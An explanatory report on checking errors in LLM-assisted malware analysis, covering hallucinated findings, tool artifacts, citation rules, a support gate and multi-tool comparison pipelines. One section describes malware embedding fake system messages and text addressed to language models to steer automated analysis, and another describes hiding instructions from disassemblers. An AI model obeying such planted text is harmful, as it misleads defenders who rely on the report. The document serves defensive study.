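# How errors in AI-assisted malware analysis are checked

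## How a model-written malware analysis is produced and where errors enter

Malware analysis means finding out what a suspect program does, such as which files it touches, which servers it contacts, how it survives a restart, and what it steals or breaks. Malware writers don't publish their source code, so an analyst usually starts from a binary, the compiled file of machine instructions, and works backwards to the program's behaviour, a process called reverse engineering. Security teams turn the results into blocklists, detection rules and published reports, but they often lack enough people who can do the analysis.

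Large language models now do part of the work of malware analysis, and some of what they write is false. A claim is one checkable statement in an analysis report, such as "the function at 0x401230 writes a Run key" (a Windows registry entry that starts a program at every login). A hallucinated finding is a claim that nothing in the sample (the file under study) supports. Many false claims are not hallucinations in this sense, which is easiest to see by following one file through the process.

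### From the file to the report

The file svcmgmt.exe is the main part of fast16, a 2005 Windows toolkit built to sabotage software that models nuclear weapons. In July 2026, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, turned their team's investigation of it into a test for language models. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reprints their account. The original analysis took one expert three weeks, but a less experienced analyst assisted by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could do it in eight to ten hours.

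Much malware arrives packed, meaning that its author has compressed or encrypted the real code, and a small stub restores it in memory when the program starts. The analyst first has to unpack it, by letting the stub run or by writing a script that repeats what the stub does. In *Beyond Classification*, Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) collected 222 older Android malware samples, of which 123 were packed and 73 were obfuscated, meaning that someone had deliberately made the code hard to follow. fast16 has more layers. Its outer file carries two further components, tied together by an encrypted framework written in Lua, a small scripting language, so an analysis that stops at the outer file describes only the wrapper.

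Next, a disassembler translates the machine code into assembly, a listing with one line per processor instruction. Each line has a virtual address, the instruction's location in memory once the system has loaded the program. IDA Pro, Ghidra, Binary Ninja and radare2 come up most in this literature. They also record cross-references, which link one place in the program to another that calls or uses it. Malware is typically stripped of the programmer's function names, so the tool substitutes labels built from addresses, such as sub_4016A0. The listing also mixes the programmer's code with everything the compiler added. In a Windows example from *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (Xuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the stripped binary had roughly ten times as many functions as the source code.

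A decompiler goes further and rebuilds approximate high-level code, usually in something like C. This code is much shorter than assembly and much easier for both people and models to follow. But Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of language models in reverse engineering, call it notoriously imprecise, with wrong data types, control flow turned into jumps, and variables with names like var1. Tools differ in what they distort. According to SentinelOne's *Building an Adversarial Consensus Engine*, Ghidra may present compiler stubs as the program's own logic, while IDA Pro's decompiler can drop register-level details.

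String extraction pulls readable text out of the file, such as web addresses, file paths, registry keys and command names. Much of this text becomes indicators, traces that defenders can search for on their own machines. But extraction misses text that a program assembles only while running. G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), one analyst's account of building and testing his own laboratory, describes an Office document with code that built its download address this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched every extracted file for web addresses and found none until the analyst steered it to an emulator, software that executes code on a simulated processor. It then found the address immediately.

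The language model enters at this point, or earlier if it runs the tools itself. A script can give it a tool's entire output in one text file, which for a raw IDA Pro disassembly can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes). The model can also request one piece at a time through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and outside programs. Cisco Talos' *Using LLM as a reverse engineering sidekick* explains how to connect a model to IDA Pro this way. SentinelOne says a typical function-level analysis takes 15 to 50 such requests. The weakness it identifies is that a model that never requests the references to a particular cryptographic constant never finds the decryption routine.

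The model works through functions, replaces labels like sub_4016A0 with descriptive names, summarises, and bases later conclusions on those names and summaries. Later steps can therefore treat an early guess as evidence. The work in the fast16 test involved renaming variables, correcting data types, sorting functions and recovering the hidden components before writing a report. The fast16 toolkit includes a kernel driver, a component with deep access to the operating system. The driver contains an engine with 101 rules for altering other programs, but it looks a lot like a rootkit (software that conceals files or processes). Working alone, models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped at the rootkit explanation. They included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which later served as assistants.

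The model produces a report that describes the file's behaviours, lists indicators, and gives a verdict on whether the file is malicious or benign. The report usually also lists ATT&CK techniques, which are entries in MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviours. Each technique has an ID.

### Where the false claims come from

Some errors enter before the model sees anything. A tool artifact is false output from a disassembler, decompiler or string extractor, which the model then repeats as fact. When SentinelOne ran its analysis pipeline, which cross-checks the output of several tools, on the macOS version of SysJoker, radare2 rendered the path on the attackers' server as /api/req_res, although the file contains /api/req/res. A detection rule with the underscore in it would never match the malware. SentinelOne's analysts don't count this as hallucination in the usual sense because the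 model reasoned properly over bad data, and that seems right. Their reasoning also suggests that a stronger model with the same input would have little chance of noticing the error.

A model may also mistake library code or dead code for something the malware can do. The evidence is in the file, but it comes from the compiler, a standard library or code that never runs. In a password-stealing program written in Go, a model first classified ordinary strings from Go's support code as a .onion address, which would point to a server on the anonymous Tor network.

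A model may also invent a function, command or address that does not exist in the sample. SentinelOne gives the example of a "download" command reported in malware that recognises only "exe" and "cmd". Such inventions can be hard to distinguish from tool artifacts. SentinelOne calls the command a pure hallucination but also traces it to an artifact in Binary Ninja's intermediate code. This report counts it as a hallucinated finding because nothing in the sample supported it.

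An overstatement draws a stronger conclusion than a true observation supports. Qian, Zheng and colleagues (2026) manually checked the behaviours that *Malaika*, their system for analysing Android malware, had attributed to a spyware sample called GolfSpy. The app requests permission to draw over other apps, and from that permission alone the system concluded that the app captures user input through fake windows. The researchers found no code that does this.

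A model can describe a function correctly and still give it the wrong ATT&CK label. Xuan and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a decompiled function that removes the hooks security software places in system libraries to watch what programs do. The model listed the correct technique, T1562 (Impair Defenses), along with four wrong ones. One of these was T1070 (Indicator Removal), which covers deleting forensic traces. When the researchers supplied the definition of T1070 and asked whether it applied, yes or no, the model still answered yes, apparently because removing hooks and deleting traces both involve removing something.

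Finally, the verdict can be wrong, sometimes even when few of the claims supporting it are false. In G DATA's test, GPT 5.1-mini judged a malicious Office document clean because it contained no macros, the small embedded programs that often carry such attacks. The document instead exploited a flaw in Office's equation editor, which doesn't require macros. The same model flagged decalage.info as a very suspicious domain, but that is the website of the analysis tool, which prints its own address in its output.

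Nobody seems to have measured well how common each of these errors is, but the GolfSpy case gives a rough idea from one sample. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.7 with added instructions for Android malware, produced nine technique labels that the scoring counted as false. Qian and colleagues reviewed each label and found that one had an ID that does not exist, four stretched real evidence (such as by treating light scrambling of data as an encrypted channel), and one was borderline. The other three correctly described what the app does, but were missing from the reference list, which documents the malware family rather than the individual file.

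### Why fluent text hides this, and why no test settles a verdict

False claims in a model-written analysis read like true ones, with the same confident tone and technical vocabulary, and often an address beside them. According to SentinelOne, pasting tool output into a model typically produces a plausible, well-structured report, but a reviewer who looks up the cited addresses finds half the functions wrong. G DATA's analyst, who has eleven years in the field, has seen people praised for posting such error-filled reports online. Even after five verification passes in his own pipeline, he still found frequent errors in indicators, in how files relate to one another, and in where the malware installs itself.

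Agreement between models is limited evidence that an analysis is correct. Five models from five companies stopped at the same wrong interpretation of fast16. SentinelLABS researchers note that most human reverse engineers also reached this interpretation at first. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, finishing all eight stages of the test in all three runs, but it declared stages clean or complete in which later review found real problems.

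In ordinary programming, compilers and tests catch some code that looks plausible but is wrong, and an exploit can be tested by checking whether it gives access. Malware classification "lacks a computable validator", according to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, which announces a system that classifies files on its own. Expert review is the only definitive check the announcement names. The problem is not just a lack of tools, because whether a behaviour is malicious depends on its context and purpose, and the purpose is not stated in the binary's instructions. For example, commercial software also protects itself against reverse engineering, and an app may have good reason to read text messages.

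Some parts of an analysis can be tested. If a model writes a script that unpacks a sample, the analyst can run it and inspect the output, after making sure that the script doesn't simply print a made-up answer. G DATA's analyst therefore has his models produce scripts wherever possible. A written explanation can't be run and checked this way. Researchers who evaluate models have the same problem. Reverse-engineering puzzles from hacking contests contain a secret string, the flag, and finding it proves success. But to score whether an agent had understood the program along the way, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, needed a second model as judge and a human expert to validate the judge.

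Examiners who wrote a program themselves know the correct answers and can check a model's analysis against them. For *SRE-Bench*, from Columbia University's DAPLab, experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs and then hardened them against analysis. The best of five frontier agents scored 61.4% per binary and completely solved 31.5% of the programs. Quesma hid backdoors in binaries of about 40 megabytes and gave the models Ghidra; Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 49% of the detection tasks. Defenders don't have the source code for malware found in the wild, so they have to check the model's analysis against an analyst's own reading of the program.

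### Measuring a check

Because no single test is enough, analysts and toolmakers put checks between the model and the final report. Three quantities describe how well a check works.

Catch rate is the share of false claims that a check rejects or flags. False rejection rate is the share of true claims that it rejects. Suppose a report contains 50 claims, 10 of them false, and a check rejects 8 of the false ones and 4 of the true ones. Its catch rate is 8/10, or 80%, and its false rejection rate is 4/40, or 10%. Both rates are needed, because a check that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. The number of errors that survive also depends on how many there were to begin with, which matters when a named analyst signs off on the result. The catch rate also depends on the mix of errors, because a check that reliably detects non-existent functions may miss every claim that overstates what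 the malware does.

The third quantity is the computing cost and the analyst's time, which don't rise and fall together. G DATA's analyst paid 5 to 20 euros per analysis when buying tokens individually. One sample had taken him six hours by hand. The models wrote a working decryption script for it in 30 minutes, and he allows an hour to verify and generalise the script, which is the part that needs an expert.

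None of the three detects what a report leaves out. If the model never reached the Lua framework inside fast16, the report contains no claim about it to accept or reject.

Published checks rarely report the share of errors caught, the share of correct findings lost, and the cost together. SentinelOne gives token counts for its pipeline and several examples of claims it rejected, but no rates. G DATA gives money and time. Qian and colleagues come closest. They ran their system on 20 Android apps with and without its Reviewer, a second model that audits each finding. The reports contained 78 technique labels that matched the reference and 40 that did not without the Reviewer, and 75 and 37 with it. If the Reviewer accounts for the whole difference, it caught about 3 of 40 false labels (7.5%) and lost about 3 of 78 true ones (4%), while the cost per app rose from $0.17 to $0.33. On its face,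 that is poor value. But the counts are averages over three runs that varied by two to five labels, so the effect may be noise, and errors in the reference list caused some true labels to be counted as false. Qian and colleagues give no figure for analyst time.

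## Requiring a code address for every claim

Analysts can't test a written explanation by running it, so the most basic check on a model-written analysis is to require every claim to cite the virtual address or function that shows it. Claims without a citation are left out of the report. For example, "the malware survives a restart" needs a supporting statement such as "the function at 0x401230 writes a Run key", which anyone with the file and a disassembler can check by reading the code at that address.

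A program can also test the citation before anyone reads the report. How much it can test depends on what the model must supply with the claim.

### The record behind each claim

An address alone is often not enough to find the evidence again. The fast16 file contains two other components, so the same address can lead to different code in each. Operating systems also load many programs at random addresses, so an address in the running program may differ from the one in the disassembler's listing. A usable record therefore identifies the exact file or unpacked layer as well as the position in it.

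| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The program writes a Run key | One statement that is either true or false |
| Location | Unpacked inner file, with its hash; function at 0x401230 | Leads a program or an analyst to the evidence |
| Quoted code | The call that sets the registry value, with the path of the key | Allows a comparison with the file |
| Tool | Ghidra, with its version number | Lets an analyst repeat the extraction and allow for the tool's known faults |
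| Status | Observation, hypothesis or validated | Shows how far the evidence goes so far |

Some evidence has no code address. G DATA's analyst used an emulator to recover a URL that existed only while the code was running, so the record has to cite an event in that run instead. Without this option, the rule would exclude true findings from the report.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a fuller version of the record as part of RARE-Guard, a set of controls placed between reverse-engineering tools and a language model. Every piece of tool output gets an identifier, and a lookup table outside the model holds its location, the tool that produced it and the kind of evidence it is. The model never writes an address itself, but cites identifiers that ordinary code looks up. It can still cite the wrong identifier, but it can't make up one that works.

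The lookup table has to be created as the tools run, because a script that pastes all their output into one text file loses the links between each line and its source. Santos-Grueiro warns that a later check can't reliably rebuild those links.

### Testing a citation automatically

Checking that the cited function exists is the easiest test, since it only compares the citation with the disassembler's list of functions. Zheng and colleagues measured how often models fail it in MalEval, their benchmark of how well models explain Android malware. For each of 255 malicious apps, the model first summarised the app's functions and scored how suspicious each one was. It then received its summaries, ranked by score, and wrote a report that had to name the functions behind each behaviour.

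The share of cited functions that were on the list the models had received ranged from 69% for Llama 3.1 8B to 93% for Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. Even the best model got about 7% of its citations wrong, although it had been given all the correct names. The formula printed in the paper divides the number of cited functions by the number supplied, but the scores only make sense as the share of citations that were real. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

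When Zheng and colleagues also gave the models each app's package details, components and signing certificate, the share of real citations fell for all seven models, from 91% to 77% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute this to the models confusing component names with function names, which look similar. Some of the bad citations probably belonged to true claims, so it makes sense to ask the model for a corrected citation before rejecting a claim.

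The next test compares the quoted code with the code at the cited address. If the program checks against output from the same tool that the model read, errors introduced by that tool will pass. For example, the faulty SysJoker path would match radare2's output. Strings should therefore be compared with the raw bytes of the file.

Decompiled code is harder to compare because it isn't in the file. The decompiler generates it, and another version may generate different code. Processor instructions are better to quote, and they are available for more files. In *LCC-LLM*, Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 34,692 Windows programs for training malware-analysis models. The decompiler RetDec produced C code for 93.8% of them, while radare2 produced assembly for 99.95%. A rule that accepted only decompiled code would leave more than 2,100 of these files with nothing to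 quote.

An exact quotation can still come from code that never runs. Cross-references show whether anything in the program refers to the quoted code or text. Cross-references should have helped with the false .onion address, since they would have led to Go's support code.

Reachability is a stronger condition than having a reference. Code is reachable if a chain of calls leads to it from a place where the program can start. Android can call into an app at many points, and Zheng and colleagues found an average of 733 per app. They followed the calls from each point and kept every function they reached, which left 689,232 of the collection's 3,187,032 functions. The paper reports a 66% reduction, but these counts imply 78%. By either figure, most of the code in these apps is poor evidence of what the apps do.

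The reachability test can also reject true claims. Some programs calculate which function to call while running, and a search through the recorded calls can miss that link. Malware authors have a reason to hide calls this way. The components inside fast16 would also look unconnected to anyone who had only the outer file. A claim that fails the test should therefore drop to a lower status but stay visible. A claim that passes may still describe code that never runs, because the chain of calls may depend on a condition that is never met.

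The hardest part to check is whether the cited code supports the claim. A program can settle some cases with a fixed rule. For a claim about a Run key, for example, it can look for the key's path and a call that sets a registry value. For most claims about behaviour, a person or another model has to read the code.

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to score whether the cited functions supported the behaviours in each report. Average scores ranged from 61% for Llama 3.1 8B to 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These scores may be too high because GPT-5-mini didn't see the code, only summaries written by the model under test. A model that misdescribed a function and then cited it consistently could score well.

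In one of their failure cases, DeepSeek-V3 correctly reported that a rootkit gains higher privileges on the phone, but it cited only shell scripts and a command that loosens file permissions as evidence. The command was a preparatory step. The malware gained its privileges by downloading and running exploit code, which the model had missed. A strict test of support would reject this true claim. That counts as a false rejection in this report, although it would also prompt the analyst to look for the exploit.

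Models also have trouble choosing which functions to cite. Zheng and colleagues removed the 10% of functions that each model had scored as most suspicious, then asked a separate classifier to name the category of malware from the rest. Its confidence fell by only 9% to 17%, so most of what identified the malware was still there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the best choices. When the researchers withheld information about each function's callers and the functions it calls, the drop in confidence shrank by 20% to 45%, depending on the model. Much of a function's purpose is visible only in the code around it, which a citation to a single address leaves out.

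### The support ladder and the Support Gate

The results of these tests can be ranked from weak evidence to strong. Santos-Grueiro calls this ranking a support ladder and records four levels of reachability.

| Level | What the record shows | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The text or code is in the file | An observation, such as "the file contains this string" |
| Referenced | Other code in the program refers to it | A hypothesis about what the program does |
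| Reachable | A chain of calls leads to it from a starting point | A claim that the program can do something, if the code actually does it |
| Executed | A trusted tool recorded it running | A claim that the program did something |

In the GolfSpy error from the previous section, the app's permission to draw over other apps supports only an observation on the ladder. The claim about fake windows would need reachable code.

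RARE-Guard turns the ladder into a procedure called the Support Gate. The gate runs as ordinary code, with no model involved, and takes a claim and the identifiers the model cited for it.

1. Look up every identifier in the table. If one is missing, the claim fails for missing evidence.
2. Keep only the records that support this particular claim. Each must also meet the rule for this kind of claim, which sets the type of evidence (text, program structure or observed behaviour) and the level of reachability.
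3. Compare the remaining records with the threshold for this kind of claim. If they fall short, the claim fails for insufficient support.
4. Otherwise, mark the claim as validated.

A claim that fails gets the status hypothesis, insufficient or blocked, depending on the kind of claim and why it failed. The gate keeps the underlying observation, so an analyst can still follow it up.

Suppose a program contains the text "credential_dump_enabled", an example adapted from Santos-Grueiro. The string extractor lists the text, and the decompiler shows a line assigning it to a variable. A model reads both and writes that the program dumps credentials, meaning it steals stored passwords.

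Both citations exist in the table, and the quoted text matches the file byte for byte. The decompiler's line shows that some code refers to the text, so the evidence ranks above the lowest level of the ladder. But the program has no reachable code that reads or copies passwords. A claim about a capability requires such code, and both records are only text. Neither record passes step 2, so the claim fails at step 3 and is downgraded to "hypothesis" or "insufficient".

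The report can still state that the file contains this text at this address. This may be useful, since the code that steals passwords could be in a component that nobody has unpacked yet. If an analyst later finds a reachable function that opens the password store and copies its contents, the report can claim that the program is able to steal passwords. To claim that it has stolen any, the report would need a record of the theft from a run.

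Because the gate is ordinary code, it gives the same answer for the same input and cannot be persuaded by text in the malware. Its weak point is step 2, which depends on rules for which records support which claim. Santos-Grueiro built small test programs and chose both the false claims and the rules before running the models. In real work, someone has to write a rule for every kind of claim, which is feasible for common actions such as deleting files or setting a Run key. It is hard to see what rule would cover the main finding about fast16, that its purpose is sabotage.

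There is also little evidence of how many false claims the gate stops. In one test, Santos-Grueiro gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 programs in which only text pointed to a false capability. Neither model made the false claim in any of the 40 drafts, so the gate had nothing to reject, and how often it would catch an error like the password example is unknown. In a companion test, the gate kept all 40 true claims. It does worse when it counts several tools' reports of the same misleading text as separate evidence.

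A report can also be wrong even when the gate's decision was correct. In a later test, the models repeated the false claim in all 32 relevant drafts, in a free-text field that the gate did not control. Santos-Grueiro solved this by having a program write the final report from the checked records alone. A pipeline that checks each claim but then asks a model for a free-form summary has the same weakness.

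### Text that the malware's author controls

A citation can prove that something is in the file, but the malware's author chose the file's contents and can include a false company name, a message that describes the program as harmless, or text addressed to a language model. Santos-Grueiro cites real cases from 2025 and 2026, including a macOS program that contains fake system messages meant to steer automated analysis away from it.

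A tool can perfectly extract text that the malware's author wrote to instruct the model, so tests for existence or matching would not catch it. RARE-Guard therefore records both who created each piece of evidence and who controls its contents. For example, if a trusted tool observes and records the program sending a network message, the record is good evidence that the program sent it. But the words in the message come from the malware's author, so the model should not treat them as instructions.

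If a file's version information names a well-known software company, the analysis report should state that the version field contains that name. It shouldn't state that the company made the program unless there is other evidence, such as a valid digital signature. Readers can then tell what the analysis established from what the program's author wanted them to believe.

Indicators need similar care, because a string that looks like a domain name may have nothing to do with an attack. In G DATA's test, for example, GPT 5.1-mini flagged the analysis tool's own website, which is a valid domain. One sensible approach is to label each indicator as confirmed by other evidence, well formed but unconfirmed, or invalid. Only confirmed indicators should go straight to a blocklist, because blocking an unconfirmed domain could cut people off from a harmless website.

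Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues validate indicators with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model checks its own draft findings before settling on an answer. They also compare the sample with threat intelligence, information that security teams have collected about known attacks. They report that their system passed all ten structured analyses of real malware samples, but that figure doesn't show how many false indicators the checks removed.

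### Which errors a citation leaves behind

The best evidence on which kinds of claims go wrong comes from *AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026). AsmRAG compares the functions in a suspect Windows program with a library of functions from known malware and harmless software. It then selects the function that best represents the matched malware family and gives it, along with its closest match from the library, to a language model, GPT-OSS 20B, which explains what the two have in common.

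This design ties each explanation to a piece of code from the start. In Karbab's comparison, 97% of its explanations led to a specific region of code, against 4% for an older technique that lists the file statistics with the most influence on a classifier.

Karbab then split 500 of these explanations into 2,148 separate claims and had Claude Opus 4.5 judge them. For each claim, Claude received the assembly code of the suspect function and its match, and had to cite specific instructions before giving its judgement. It judged each claim three times, and the majority decided. A claim counted as supported if both functions showed it, partly supported if it held for the match but was hard to recover from the suspect function, and unsupported if neither function showed it.

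| Kind of claim | Number | Supported | Partly supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers, constants and loops | 1,084 | 97.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Code structure and use of system functions | 617 | 90.8% | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| Behaviour, such as the code's role in an attack | 447 | 81.6% | 11.1% | 7.3% |
| All claims | 2,148 | 91.1% | 6.3% | 2.6% |

Claims about behaviour were unsupported about 15 times as often as claims about registers and constants. A typical error was to name a specific protocol for contacting the attackers' server when nothing in the assembly showed it. (The three rows, weighted by their counts, give 2.3% unsupported overall and not 2.6%, a discrepancy that the paper doesn't explain.)

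A strict citation rule would reject more claims than the last column shows, because a claim must be true of the file under study, and partly supported claims rest mainly on a similar function from another file. If the rule rejected those too, the total would be about 18% of the claims about behaviour and 3% of those about registers and constants.

The 2.6% rate of unsupported claims came from Claude's annotations, though Karbab in one place attributes it to analysts. One reverse engineer with 11 years of experience checked a sample of 200 claims and disagreed with Claude on 19. Three of these disagreements were between "supported" and "unsupported". That is a lot, because at a rate of 2.6% a sample of 200 contains only about five unsupported claims. The sample is too small to show how often Claude accepts a false claim. Claude also saw only two functions at a time, so it couldn't notice that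 a function was never called.

A second audit used a script instead of a model's judgement. Karbab had the source code for some of the malware, which came from a public collection, and took 120 explanations of these programs. The script searched the source for every algorithm and constant that the explanations named, and failed to find 11 of 527 (2.1%). Most of the 11 were overly specific names, such as "CRC-32" (a standard checksum) for a hash function that the malware's author had written. This method can also be wrong, because an algorithm's name can appear in the source without the function using it, and a programmer can implement an algorithm without writing its name.

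Neither audit measured how many errors a citation rule would catch, but in both, a model given the code rarely invented a register or a constant. An invented constant is also easy to detect, because a program can search the quoted instructions for it.

The false "CRC-32" claim is much harder to catch because the function exists, the quotation can match, the code can be reachable, and it does calculate a hash. Only someone who compares the calculation with the real CRC-32 would notice the error. The wrong ATT&CK labels that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave to the hook-removing function are similar. A citation shows the reader where to look for such mistakes, but automatic tests of the citation will not find them.

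AsmRAG's low error rates may not carry over to other systems. Its model explains one function at a time, with the assembly in its input. A model that reports on a whole program often works from its own earlier summaries. This was the case in MalEval, where 7% to 31% of the cited functions weren't on the list.

### What a citation costs the reader

An analyst can find the cited code quickly, because disassemblers can jump to an address and a report can turn each address into a link that opens the function. Reading the code takes longer. An analyst can check a constant by reading a few instructions, but checking a claim about behaviour may require reading the functions that call the cited one and tracing where its data comes from.

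If each check took two minutes, a report with 50 claims would take an hour and 40 minutes to check. The real time should be lower when several claims cite the same function, as in AsmRAG's explanations, which contain about four claims each. These are only rough illustrations, because studies of citation tend to measure models, not analysts. Zheng and colleagues publish a Workload Reduction Score, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 50.67%. But they calculate it from report quality, citation scores and classification accuracy, without timing anyone, so it doesn't mean that the model would halve an analyst's work.

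An analyst with limited time can check claims about behaviour first. In Karbab's audit, these made up a fifth of all claims but about two-thirds of the unsupported ones, although each takes longer to check than a constant.

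## Comparing the output of several disassemblers and decompilers

A program that checks a model's citation against output from the same tool the model used will accept that tool's mistakes. A second tool processes the same bytes with different code, so it often makes different mistakes, and a mismatch between the two outputs shows where at least one may be wrong. This comparison works well against tool artifacts but does much less against a misleading string that the malware's author put in the file, because every tool will extract the string correctly.

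### Why the tools disagree

A program file doesn't reliably mark which bytes are instructions and which are data. On x86 processors, which most PCs use, an instruction can be anywhere from 1 to 15 bytes long, so a disassembler that starts one byte too late will read different instructions.

*Evaluating Disassembly Errors With Only Binaries* (Wijayadi, Yap and colleagues, 2025) describes the two main methods disassemblers use. Linear sweep decodes the bytes in order and makes errors where data sits among the instructions. Recursive descent starts at the program's entry point and follows its jumps and calls. This avoids most embedded data, but the tool cannot follow an indirect jump, whose destination the program calculates while running. radare2, Ghidra and IDA Pro all use recursive descent and fill the gaps with rules of thumb, such as searching for byte patterns that usually begin a function.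 Pang and colleagues (2020) found in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About x86/x64 Binary Disassembly* that these rules differ between tools and trade coverage against accuracy.

To measure the errors, Wijayadi and colleagues ran ordinary programs, recorded the instructions that executed, and looked for each one in the disassemblers' listings. If an instruction ran but is missing from the listing, the listing is certainly wrong. No recursive descent tool was best on every program. On a program called perlbench, compiled without optimisation, radare2 got 13,869 executed instructions wrong and Ghidra none. With heavy optimisation, Ghidra got 7,016 wrong and radare2 nine. Indirect jumps and calls caused over 99% of the errors that the researchers traced to control flow in Ghidra and IDA Pro.

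Decompilers introduce more disagreements because they have to infer the types, variables and control structures that the compiler discarded. Hex-Rays, the decompiler in IDA Pro, sometimes treats a function as returning its result in one register when the function uses two. According to *SCRIBE* (2026), which describes a system for repairing decompiled code, the output then omits half of the return value.

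Gao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DecompileBench*, tested how often decompiled code behaves like the original. They took 23,400 functions from 130 open-source programs, recompiled the decompiled version of each, put it back into its program, and checked whether the program took the same branches on the same inputs. It did for 42% of functions decompiled by Hex-Rays, 28% by Ghidra and 15% by Binary Ninja. Many of the failures were functions whose decompiled code didn't compile, but such code need not mislead a reader. The figures imply that, among functions that did compile, about 72%, 67% and 61% respectively behaved like the original.

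Other tests give very different error rates. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites 2024 research that flagged about 5% of functions (4,515 of roughly 93,000) as incorrectly decompiled by Ghidra. The methods differ, and neither figure is an error rate for malware.

### What a disagreement reveals

A disagreement tells the analyst where to look, and the kind of disagreement suggests what to look at.

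| What differs | Likely cause | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The same string has different characters | One tool misread the text | Read the raw bytes |
| A function appears in only one listing | The tools use different rules for finding functions | Disassemble at that address and look for code that leads there |
| Two decompilers show different return values or types | One of them guessed wrongly | Read the assembly |
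| Only one tool shows a command or string | An artifact, or hidden text that only one tool decoded | Search the bytes, then repeat the decoding |

Agreement between tools is harder to interpret because they can make the same mistake. Wijayadi and colleagues wrote a small program with an indirect jump, and Ghidra, radare2 and IDA Pro each missed the 14 instructions at the jump's destinations. In one build of the compression program xz, Ghidra and IDA Pro both left out nearly 1,000 bytes of code that ran, apparently because the preceding instructions looked like the end of a function. Some tools also share components. Binary Ninja incorporates Nucleus, a separate function-finding tool, so agreement between those two on where functions begin would be weak evidence that they are right.

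An attacker can deliberately hide code from several disassemblers at once. Wijayadi and colleagues inserted an instruction that crashes a benchmark program and placed it where disassemblers tend to fail. The instruction ran, but it was missing from the listings of radare2, Ghidra, the analysis framework angr and the linear-sweep tool objdump. This was a proof of concept on a harmless program, though malware authors have a stronger motive than most to use the technique.

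### The SentinelLABS pipeline

In March 2026, SentinelOne's SentinelLABS team published a five-step pipeline for analyzing macOS malware that uses disagreement between tools. An orchestrator, a model that assigns tasks and keeps the results, manages four agents, one for each tool. Each agent is a model that runs its tool and interprets the output.

1. **Extract everything.** A short script runs each tool without its graphical interface and writes its strings, imports, function signatures and cross-references to a text file. The agents therefore don't depend on asking the right question, as they would with interactive queries. The price is that they can't explore the program as they go.
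2. **Run the agents in series.** The order is radare2, Ghidra, Binary Ninja, IDA Pro. Each agent receives the findings so far, checks them against its own tool's output, and adds new ones. Its prompt tells it to act as a highly skeptical peer and to formally reject a claim that its tool contradicts, with a reason.
3. **Keep a shared record.** The findings pass between agents in three tables, for verified capabilities, claims flagged for review and rejected claims. Agents mark each finding AGREE or DISAGREE, and a rejected claim keeps the name of the tool that rejected it.
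4. **Review the findings again.** In a second round, which the team calls the Gauntlet, the Ghidra agent reviews the IDA Pro agent's claims, the Binary Ninja agent reviews the Ghidra agent's, and the IDA Pro agent gives the final verdict.
5. **Write the report.** A separate agent turns the surviving claims into a report, in which each capability has a virtual address and a piece of decompiled code.

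The pipeline caught all three of the SentinelOne errors described earlier. Ghidra's decompiler extracted the SysJoker path correctly, which showed that radare2's version was an artifact. The Gauntlet kept the false .onion address and the invented "download" command out of the report.

Comparing the agents' output also preserved a correct finding. In a sample of the WizardUpdate malware, only the Ghidra agent found strings hidden with XOR, a simple scrambling operation, so a majority vote of the four agents would have discarded the finding. The other three confirmed it when prompted specifically to check whether the Ghidra agent was right or hallucinating.

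The confirmation is weaker than it looks because the later agents already had the answer they were checking. SentinelOne chose this design deliberately and describes the result as a cumulative chain of evidence, not as independent votes. An agent can also accept a false claim because it is already in the table. All four agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so they may make the same reasoning errors. Using a different model for validation is meant to avoid this problem.

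The pipeline can introduce errors of its own. In early runs, the scripts printed "Analysis complete" even when a tool had failed, and the agent then produced nonsensical findings from an empty file. The team fixed this by making the scripts stop with an error message.

#### What it costs and what it has shown

In the Gauntlet, an agent uses about 44,000 tokens, less than half as many as a raw IDA Pro dump, because it reads only the shared tables and the contested claims. This saves money, but a reviewer that doesn't reread the disassembly can't detect what the tables left out. If all four first-round agents used 100,000 tokens each and three reviewers used 44,000 each, the total would be about 530,000, not counting the orchestrator and the report writer. The bill should be lower than this total suggests, because Anthropic charges up to 90% less for input that a model reads repeatedly.

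The orchestrator and the report writer use Claude Opus 4.6, which raises the cost by 30% to 50% over running everything on Sonnet. SentinelOne considers this worthwhile because Opus is better at noticing when findings contradict each other. The company gives no figure for the analyst's time.

SentinelOne reports individual cases but no catch rate, even though its team tested the design on a known SysJoker sample to compare the results with human analysts' work.

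Efe and Raina (2026), in *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification*, measured how adding a second decompiler's output affects models' verdicts, but not their individual claims. They compiled 50 harmless and 50 malicious C programs, decompiled each with Ghidra and RetDec, and asked models for a verdict from one output or both. The scores below are F1 for malicious programs, which falls when a model misses malware or flags harmless code.

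| Model | Better single decompiler | Both decompilers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75.0 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.9 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3 35B | 79.5 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.3 | 85.4 |

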